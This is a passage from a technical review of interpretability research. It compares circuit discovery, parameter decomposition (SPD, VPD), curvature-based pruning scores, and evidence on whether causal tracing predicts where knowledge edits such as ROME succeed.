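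Effects at different positions can also cancel within a single prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used attribution patching to score the connections between components of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They compared a ranking that summed absolute scores over positions with one that summed the signed scores over positions first. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. Dilution had a similar effect, since ranking connections by their largest effect at any one position, instead of by the sum of their absolute effects, changed 17.5% of the top 1%.

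A model may use different computations for different prompts, even within a single task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for the Mary-and-John task one prompt at a time and found that the circuits formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended on the order of the names, and in a small Pythia model they depended on details of the wording. Averaging over all the prompts can produce a ranking that doesn't describe any of these circuits well.

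Scoring each group of inputs separately avoids this blending, but finding different circuits does not establish that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used patching to extract 75 circuits for copying sequences of rare or common tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Yet connections found with tokens of one frequency generally worked for tokens of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

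Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations showed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. In all six, the extracted circuits differed in function as well as connections.

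## Do curvature scores group weights into the mechanisms that ablation finds?

A network's computations need not follow the boundaries between heads and MLP layers. A head may take part in several computations, each of which may also use parts of other heads. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for units that fit the computations better. It writes the weights as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Merullo and colleagues also split weight matrices into simple pieces, but they took theirs from K-FAC instead of learning them by training. A mechanism may consist of several pieces, so researchers also need to decide which pieces belong together, and they can use either curvature or ablation to do so.

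### From gradients to ablation

Apollo Research developed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), and tested it on toy models. APD split a network's weights into pieces, which it trained to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to matter as few at a time as possible on each input. It used gradients to estimate how much each piece mattered on an input, then ran the network with only the top $k$ pieces and trained them to reproduce the original output.

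*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradients because first-order estimates, as in attribution patching, often predict the effect of a large change poorly. In APD these errors also compound, since a wrong estimate selects the wrong pieces and training then fits those pieces to the network's behaviour. APD also required researchers to guess $k$ in advance, and every piece took as much memory as the whole network.

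The new method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, $W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^\top$. Piece $c$ reads its input along the direction $v_c$ and writes its output along $u_c$. Its causal importance on input $x$, $g_c(x)$, is 0 if one can remove any amount of the piece without changing the network's output, and 1 if one cannot remove any. Measuring this directly would take too many runs, so small auxiliary networks learn to predict it. Training tests the predictions by shrinking every piece by a random amount:

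$$W'(x)=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top,\qquad m_c=g_c(x)+\bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)r_c,$$

where each $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The shrunken network must still reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every $g_c$ toward zero.

Unlike a curvature score, this definition covers large changes. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that SPD requires pieces to be completely removable, not just to have little effect when changed slightly from their trained values. SPD also handles redundancy better than ablating one piece at a time, which gives two interchangeable pieces scores of zero. SPD can't give both an importance of zero, because some random masks would then remove most of both and change the output.

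SPD decomposed a toy residual MLP trained to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ to each of 100 inputs $x_i$, using only 50 neurons. It split the MLP's input matrix into 100 pieces, one for each input. When Bushnaq and colleagues spread the neurons over two or three layers, each input had its own piece in every layer. The pieces that serve the same input belong to one mechanism, so these networks can test whether a method groups pieces correctly.

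### A language model in 9,972 pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, uses random masks and also searches for the masks that damage the output most. They explain why the search is needed with a fake decomposition with one piece per training text, each built to reproduce the network's output on that text. Running only the piece marked as important would reproduce the output perfectly, even though the pieces would have nothing to do with how the network computes. This decomposition fails once the unimportant pieces can be present or absent in any combination.

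The 24 weight matrices yielded 9,972 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. Running the model with only the pieces of nonzero importance raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The worst masks found by a 20-step search caused a KL divergence of 0.83, but a 160-step search found masks that caused 25.3. Pieces with zero importance are therefore safe to remove in most combinations, but not all.

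VPD also added an explicit grouping step, which merges pieces that tend to be important at the same positions. By default, this step treats any importance above 0.01 as 1 and everything else as 0.

### Joint use and similar effects

Two pieces can be alike because they are used together or because they have similar effects on the output. Suppose piece A raises the logit of a closing parenthesis wherever one is due, and piece B lowers the logit of a full stop in the same places. Piece C also raises the logit of a closing parenthesis, but only after a colon, to complete a smiley. Grouping by joint use would put A with B, while grouping by output effect would put A with C.

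K-FAC combines both kinds of information. For two pieces of the same matrix, the overlap it assigns is

$$(u_i^\top G\,u_j)\,(v_i^\top A\,v_j).$$

The first factor compares the pieces' effects on the output. The second is the average product of the numbers they read from the input, so it depends on whether they are active together. A similarity based only on output gradients omits the second factor. But the full product does not measure joint importance either, because later layers may cancel the effect of a strongly active piece. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for heads, using joint activity to propose groups and ablation to check them.

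Grouping also differs from ranking in that it needs a number for each pair of pieces rather than one per piece. Pieces of the same mechanism may differ greatly in importance, and equally important pieces may be unrelated. Cosine similarity divides out the size of each piece's effect, which a Fisher ranking uses. Curvature could therefore fail at grouping and still rank pieces well.

### Twenty networks with known mechanisms

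William Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a preregistered test on Goodfire's site, compared ten ways of measuring the similarity between the pieces of a decomposed network, keeping the pieces fixed. His main hypothesis was that Fisher cosine, which compares pieces by their output gradients, would recover the known mechanisms better than joint causal importance. He used 20 published decompositions of residual MLPs, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD, and took the correct groups from the networks' weights.

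He scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index, $R$, is the share of all pairs of pieces on which two groupings agree, either by putting both pieces in one group or by separating them. The adjusted index subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given the group sizes:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{R-\mathbb E[R]}{1-\mathbb E[R]}.$$

A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0. Suppose the true groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and a method returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 0.67. Chance agreement is 0.51, so the adjusted index is 0.32. Correcting for chance matters most when groups are small. If 200 pieces form 100 true pairs, a method that gives every piece the wrong partner still agrees with the true grouping on 99% of pairs, but its adjusted index is about 0.

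The table shows the average index when each method was given the correct number of groups. It also shows the AUC, the probability that a pair from the same mechanism gets a higher similarity than a pair from different mechanisms. An AUC of 0.5 means the similarity gives no information about whether a pair shares a mechanism.

| Similarity measure | Adjusted Rand index | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Joint importance, continuous | 0.99 | 1.00 |
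| Joint importance, threshold 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Joint importance, threshold 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Tangent-field (also uses gradients) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Shuffled control | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 |

The result was the opposite of Mayner's prediction. Joint importance scored at least 0.97 in every family of networks, and Fisher cosine scored slightly below zero in all of them. The version of joint importance that uses VPD's default threshold did noticeably worse than the other two.

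K-FAC's high AUC shows that it contains much more information about pairs than its groupings suggest. In the example with 200 pieces, there are 100 true pairs and 19,800 false ones. At an AUC of 0.94, a true pair would on average rank below more than 1,100 false pairs, easily enough to spoil the grouping. K-FAC's results also differed greatly between the two kinds of decomposition. It scored 0.80 on the five made with VPD, so its overall average implies only about 0.06 on the 15 made with SPD. But Mayner had excluded the VPD networks' output matrices, which failed a quality check, so the difference may come from the matrices scored rather than from the decomposition method.

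Joint importance had an advantage in this test because SPD and VPD train each piece to be important on as few inputs as possible. If training succeeds in a residual MLP, the pieces that serve one input become important together, and joint importance should group them almost perfectly. The near-perfect score confirms that the decompositions worked, but it is weaker evidence that joint importance would do as well in a network that is harder to decompose. This advantage doesn't explain Fisher cosine's failure, since Fisher cosine did no better than shuffled labels.

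The "known" mechanisms are also not fully established. APD split the one-layer network's output matrix into about 100 mechanisms, but Bushnaq and colleagues concluded from SPD that the whole matrix was a single mechanism. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's better-than-expected performance to an unintended mixing of its inputs, so the network may not compute 100 separate functions in the way researchers first thought.

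### The 67-million-parameter model

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of the language model that VPD decomposed, so Mayner tested how useful the groups were. He had planned to test them on texts from documents not used for grouping, but the data did not show which document each text came from. Before computing any test results, he amended the plan to require only that the test sequences differ from those used for grouping.

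The main test measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions when some groups of pieces were kept and the rest were masked. The score was the area under the curve of this divergence against the total rank of the groups kept, with lower being better. With 1,024 groups, K-FAC's area was 0.0109 larger than joint importance's, and Fisher cosine's was 0.0113 larger. Both gaps are large, given that the average area on validation data was only 0.0080. The area for a control that ignored the gradients' directions was only 0.0070 larger than joint importance's, so using those directions did not help.

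A second test selected groups for a particular behaviour and measured their necessity and recovery. Necessity is how much removing the selected groups from the full model lowers the log-probability of the right token. Recovery is the share of the gap between a model with all pieces off and one with all pieces on that the selected groups restore by themselves. The table gives two of the test prompts: "The prose insertion is (the internal identifier", which needs a closing parenthesis, and "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which continues with "her".

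| Grouped by | Parenthesis: necessity | Parenthesis: recovery | "her": necessity | "her": recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint importance | 18.26 | 0.994 | 14.24 | 0.999 |
| K-FAC | 5.69 | 0.916 | 1.78 | 0.001 |
| Tangent-field | 4.67 | 0.883 | 1.66 | −0.002 |

Removing the groups found by joint importance made "her" about 1.5 million times less likely, while removing the groups found by K-FAC made it six times less likely. Across all the prompts, the necessity of K-FAC's groups was about 8 units of log-probability lower than that of the joint-importance groups, for both closing delimiters and possessive pronouns.

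The groups from joint importance also disrupted unrelated text more, so they may have scored well on necessity partly because they were larger or more widely used. Size is less likely to explain the first test, which compared the groupings at equal rank. But both tests rely on ablation, and VPD trained its importance values to predict which parts the model does not need. The tests show that joint importance gives better groups for ablating or isolating a behaviour, but not that it finds the model's true mechanisms.

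It is not yet clear whether any of this carries over to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one from another piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For VPD's pieces, it chose correctly 37% of the time in GPT-2 small, but only 22% in Qwen-3-8B and 20% in Gemma-2-2B, where 20% is the rate expected from guessing. Pieces from their own method, which learns to reconstruct each matrix's output locally, scored 57% to 68%. VPD needs careful tuning, so better settings might narrow this gap. But no similarity measure can group pieces into mechanisms if the pieces have no coherent meaning.

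### A benchmark that Fisher won

Mayner also tested 27 artificial decompositions in which he knew the correct groups by construction. Fisher cosine scored 0.36 on these and K-FAC scored 0.31, while both versions of joint importance that he tested scored about zero.

He does not conclude that Fisher works whenever joint importance fails. Before the main test, he required an AUC of at least 0.60 for joint importance to count as a working baseline, and on these decompositions its thresholded version reached only 0.47. The learned importance values contained no information about the groups, so Fisher beat a failed baseline, on decompositions made with one recipe. Fisher cosine also fell below the 0.60 standard on the 20 published networks, where its AUC was 0.42. The published networks are the better guide for someone using a successful decomposition. When the importance values are uninformative,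 the artificial cases are a reason to try Fisher or K-FAC.

Another set of constructed cases varied how often pieces were used together and how similar their output effects were. When pieces had the same output effect but were used independently, like the two that raise the closing parenthesis, joint importance beat Fisher by 0.48. When their use had a correlation of 0.5, its lead fell to 0.22. Fisher scored 0.16 higher on average across all the cases, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.34, so the overall comparison was inconclusive.

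## Which measurement predicts the effect of changing the weights?

Curvature scores describe the effects of changing weights, so they should be most useful to someone who plans to change them. Pruning deletes weights, quantisation rounds them, further training adjusts them, and editing rewrites them to replace one fact with another. These changes differ in size and direction, and no single score predicts the effects of all of them.

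### The cost of deleting a weight

Let $E$ be the training error, and let $g$ and $H$ be its gradient and Hessian with respect to the weights $w$. Changing the weights by $\Delta$ changes the error by

$$E(w+\Delta)-E(w)=g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta+O(\|\Delta\|^3).$$

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla assumed that training had reached a minimum, which makes $g$ zero, and that the error is quadratic all the way to the deletion, which removes the higher terms. Deleting weight $i$ means setting $\Delta_i=-w_i$ and leaving the other weights alone, so the cost, or saliency, is

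$$s_i=\tfrac12H_{ii}w_i^2.$$

They also assumed that the cross terms $H_{ij}$ between different weights are zero. These terms do not matter when deleting a single weight, but without this assumption, the increase in loss from deleting several weights is not the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone.

Deleting a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 raises the loss by an estimated $\tfrac12\times50\times0.1^2=0.25$. Deleting a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.5 raises it by an estimated 1. The loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the first weight as to an equal change in the second, but deleting the first weight raises the loss only a quarter as much because that weight is much closer to zero.

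Each assumption can fail. If training stopped early and the error still has a slope of 3 along the first weight, deleting that weight changes the error by $-0.3+0.25=-0.05$, which is an improvement. If instead the slope is zero but the two weights have a cross term of −4, deleting both raises the error by $0.25+1-0.8=0.45$, which is less than the increase of 1 from deleting the second weight alone.

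Hassibi and Stork used the cross terms to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion. Minimising $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ subject to $\Delta_i=-w_i$ gives a cost of

$$\frac{w_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

In the same example, deleting the second weight increases the loss by 0.36 instead of 1 if the first weight moves from 0.1 to −0.06 to compensate.

The formula also applies to whole components. If $E$ is the KL divergence from the trained model, the formula estimates that deleting all of a component's output weights raises $E$ by half the gain Fisher, including the cross terms between weights. The close match between the gain Fisher and zero ablation in Pythia-1B is therefore an instance of the *Optimal Brain Damage* estimate applied to whole components.

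### Rounding weights and protecting them

Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. If the points are a distance $s$ apart, the rounding error is roughly uniform between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. Its average square is $s^2/12$, so the expected increase in loss is $H_{ii}s^2/24$, regardless of the size of the weight. But in some number formats, including floating point, $s$ is roughly proportional to $|w_i|$, so the expected increase in loss is roughly proportional to the saliency for deletion.

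| Change | Weight 0.1, curvature 50 | Weight 2, curvature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Move by 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Delete | 0.25 | 1 |
| Round, grid spacing 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.00021 |
| Round, grid spacing a tenth of the weight | 0.00021 | 0.00083 |

Further training raises a different problem, because the new task decides which way the weights move. To protect an old task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a Fisher penalty to the new task's loss:

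$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of parameter values learned on the old task, $F_i$ is the Fisher value of parameter $i$ on the old task's data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. At $\lambda=1$, the penalty is the quadratic estimate of how far the predictions on the old data have moved, without the cross terms between parameters.

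Suppose the new task needs the sum of the two weights above to rise by 1, and their curvatures are their Fisher values. Raising the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.99 harms the old task least, increasing its loss by about 0.25. Splitting the rise evenly would increase the loss by 6.3. The penalty therefore puts nearly all of the change on the second weight, even though deleting that weight did more harm than deleting the first. This is correct because the penalty should reflect how far a weight can safely move from its present value, not whether the network can do without it.

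Like other Fisher scores, the penalty becomes unreliable if the weights move far, and it protects only the abilities the model uses on the old data. A penalty computed on general text would barely restrict changes along the low-curvature directions whose removal with K-FAC damaged arithmetic.

### Early tests on filters and attention heads

Pruning gives the most direct test of a removal score, because one can delete each component and measure the damage. Molchanov and colleagues did this for the filters of several image networks in 2019. They did not assume that training had reached a minimum, so they kept the slope and squared the whole estimate. On ResNet-18, the estimate's rank correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.957 using both slope and curvature, and 0.924 using the slope alone. The correlation was 0.901 for the *Optimal Brain Damage* score and 0.861 for weight size.

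Weight size did much worse on networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Its correlations on three networks were 0.587, 0.812 and 0.300, compared with 0.965, 0.999 and 0.932 for a slope-based score that averaged over a small batch of images before squaring. Size alone is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate that includes the network's sensitivity.

A high correlation did not guarantee good pruning. Pruning ResNet-18 with the *Optimal Brain Damage* score, for example, worked poorly. Molchanov and colleagues squared the score when computing the correlation but kept its sign when pruning, as the original method prescribes. Some filters had negative curvature, so the signed score ranked them first for removal, even when removing them would change the loss a great deal.

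Scores also go out of date as pruning proceeds, and those computed once at the start did clearly worse than those recomputed after each round. On the larger ResNet-101, removing 10,000 filters in one step and then retraining gave an error of 25.3%, versus 24.6% for gradual removal. *OrthoReg* (2020) gives a reason to expect this. Adding up scores assumes that the filters are independent, but filters in the same layer tend to produce highly correlated outputs.

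Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did the corresponding study for attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They used a translation model and BERT, an early language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads one at a time. In one part of the translation model, removing a head caused a statistically significant change in translation quality for only eight of the 96 heads, and four of those eight removals improved it.

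They then scored each head by the average absolute slope of the loss with respect to a multiplier on the head's output. The gain Fisher measures sensitivity to the same multiplier. When they removed heads in order of this score, lowest first, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT with no noticeable drop in performance. Removing more heads made performance fall sharply.

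Pruning heads in order of their gradient scores worked better than pruning them in order of the measured effect of removing each head alone. This is surprising because, for the translation model, Michel and colleagues measured those effects on the same test set they used to judge the pruning. One likely reason is that translation quality and accuracy are coarse measures, so removing one head usually changed them by little more than noise, whereas the slope of the loss varies smoothly. Another likely reason is that the effects of removing single heads poorly predict the effect of removing 50 together. Neither reason implies that the gradient is a better estimate of the effect of removing a single head.

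Most pruned networks are trained further, which can erase the differences that a removal score predicts. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the scores of the deleted parameters with the final network's test accuracy. Kendall's $\tau$ was −0.006 for weight magnitude and 0.046 for a gradient-based score from Molchanov et al., neither detectably different from zero. A score can therefore accurately predict the immediate damage without predicting which network will be best after further training.

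### Do edits work best where tracing finds the fact?

ROME edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the output weights of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues used it to change the location a model gives for the Space Needle to Paris. They chose the layer by causal tracing, their form of activation patching, which adds noise to the input and then restores selected activations. This choice assumes that the layer that carries a fact is also the best one to edit.

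In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They measured success with the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

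The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all facts and layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, tracing alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The rewrite score may be a weak test of tracing because it left little to explain. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of its variance probably comes from failed edits at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also scored edits by whether the new answer appeared when they reworded the prompt. On that measure, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

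For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, adding tracing raised the share of variance explained only from 92.7% to 92.9%. This makes it less likely that tracing added little because the facts were spread over so many layers that any edit hit part of them. Zeroing the activations instead of restoring them also gave correlations near zero.

A third possibility is that inserting a false fact is the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried edits with other aims, including one in which the model had to give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject, as in tracing. The table shows the share of variance in the rewrite score that each set of predictors explained.

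| Aim of the edit | Method | Layer only | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen the true answer | ROME | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Give the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

When the edit used the same input as the tracing, a small relationship between tracing results and editing success reappeared, which supports the view that tracing and editing usually measure different things. Even then, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact would have worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each one. The study covers two fairly small models and short factual prompts, so its results may not extend to other kinds of knowledge.

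### Later tests, from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly supported the result for single facts, but findings for averages are more mixed. Averages matter because Meng and colleagues chose their layer using the average trace over many facts, whereas the regressions test whether differences between facts predict success.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared how the average tracing effect and average editing success varied across layers. The models they tested fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation between the two measurements was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked in layers where the tracing effect had already dropped. Both measurements used overlapping groups of layers, which smooths the profiles and makes a high correlation more likely.

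Park and Jo also located the facts in Dream by removing MLP outputs and by multiplying gradients by activations. Both profiles had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing, so the failure in Dream is not specific to tracing. All three activation-based measures gave similar profiles of where recall happens, and only the weight edits gave a different one.

For individual facts, the trace may be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but such noise would weaken any correlation with editing success. The near-zero correlations from GPT-J may therefore partly reflect an unreliable measurement.

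There may also be little to gain from choosing a separate layer for each fact instead of using one layer for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models with a refined version of ROME. On one set of questions, editing each fact at its own best layer gave Gemma3-12B a rewrite accuracy of 99.97%, compared with 97.6% for the best single layer. The gap was wider on facts from biographies, at 93.0% against 85.4%. The best layers differed between models but changed little between data sets.

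*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the choice of layers made little difference to basic edit success in a Gemma3 model that handles both images and text. The success rate was 95.2% at layers chosen by tracing, 94.8% at the last three layers and 96.0% at layers chosen separately for each input. On a stricter test of whether edits generalised, layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0% and the last three layers scored 70.9%.

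All these studies infer where a fact is stored, so a poor inference could explain a poor match. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the location themselves. *LACUNA* (2026) does so in a testbed for unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge, because checking one localisation method against another is circular. In a similar experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) planted artificial facts in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B, then tried to remove them by changing either the original weights or a small set of added weights. Its localisation method was highly accurate (AUROC 0.98), but changing the added weights worked better for 35 of 36 targets. The storage site matched the better place to intervene for only 17 targets, about as many as expected by chance.

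This is stronger evidence than the correlations with tracing because the true location was known, but it comes from one model and one unlearning method. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a case that favours localisation. In models that process images and text, certain MLP layers were important for making the model forget one person without harming the rest. The paper found those layers by combining causal tracing with tests on the parameters themselves, so this does not show that tracing alone would have been enough.

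### Where information passes and where an edit can act

Causal tracing measures which layers carry a fact during an ordinary run of the network, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. These locations can differ because every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others have added. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

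A layer that plays no part in a behaviour can even be a good place to change it. Take an MLP layer with two neurons and the output

$$a=w_1h_1+w_2h_2,\qquad w_1=0,\quad w_2=1.$$

On one prompt $h_1=1$ and on another $h_1=-1$, with $h_2=0$ on both. The layer outputs 0 on both, so swapping, zeroing or scaling its output has no effect, and patching correctly gives it a score of zero. But raising $w_1$ to 1 makes the output 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. The edit uses information that the layer receives but normally does not pass on.

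The Fisher matrix reflects this possibility. Its entry for $w_1$ is the average of $h_1^2F_a$, where $F_a$ is the curvature with respect to the layer's output, and this is positive if later layers respond to $a$. The gain Fisher, however, is zero because scaling an output of zero changes nothing. The directions that made the Fisher trace match ablation poorly are therefore relevant for predicting where an edit could work.

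*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found the same mechanism in GPT-2 XL. It searched an MLP layer's neuron activations for a single direction along which patching would change a recalled fact. It found such directions in many layers, although patching the layer's whole activation had almost no effect. Each direction was the sum of two parts. The first varied with the subject, but the output weights mapped it to zero. The second could affect the output but normally varied little. Patching along the direction used the difference between subjects in the first part to change the second, which changed the output.

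ROME edits were nearly equivalent to interventions of this kind in layers 20 to 35. Without the part that the output weights ignore, the equivalent interventions had rewrite scores below 0.001. This explains how ROME can succeed in layers that do not normally recall the fact, so its success in a layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached the same conclusion about attention heads. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they selected the 16 of 1,024 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a simple intervention, shifting those heads made the model more truthful than shifting random heads did. But when they optimised the intervention for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as tuning the output weights of every layer. Optimising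 the intervention on a single head was enough for five of 24 heads chosen at random. This is a reason for caution about using edits to confirm a location, but it does not test patching's rankings, because they selected the original heads by reading activations.

If the aim is to choose a layer to edit, a score based on weights should have an advantage over tracing. Datta and colleagues took the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights, once for the old answer and once for the new one, and scored the layer by the product of the two gradients, summed over a sample of facts:

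$$\phi_L=\sum_i\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old}_i)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new}_i).$$

Because the old and new answers differ, the score depends on whether the weights that affect the old answer also affect the new one. If the answers were the same, each term would be the squared length of a gradient, which is one example's contribution to the trace of the empirical Fisher.

In GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way improved an overall measure of editing by a modest average of 1.9% compared with layers chosen by tracing, which did better than random layers. An older gradient-based method did much worse than tracing, so using weight gradients is not enough by itself to pick good layers. On the biographical facts, rewrite accuracy was 69% at the layer chosen by tracing, 75% at the one chosen by the gradient product and 83% at the best fixed layer. Datta and colleagues could find that best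 layer only by trying edits at every layer. Park and Jo also chose their layers by testing them directly.
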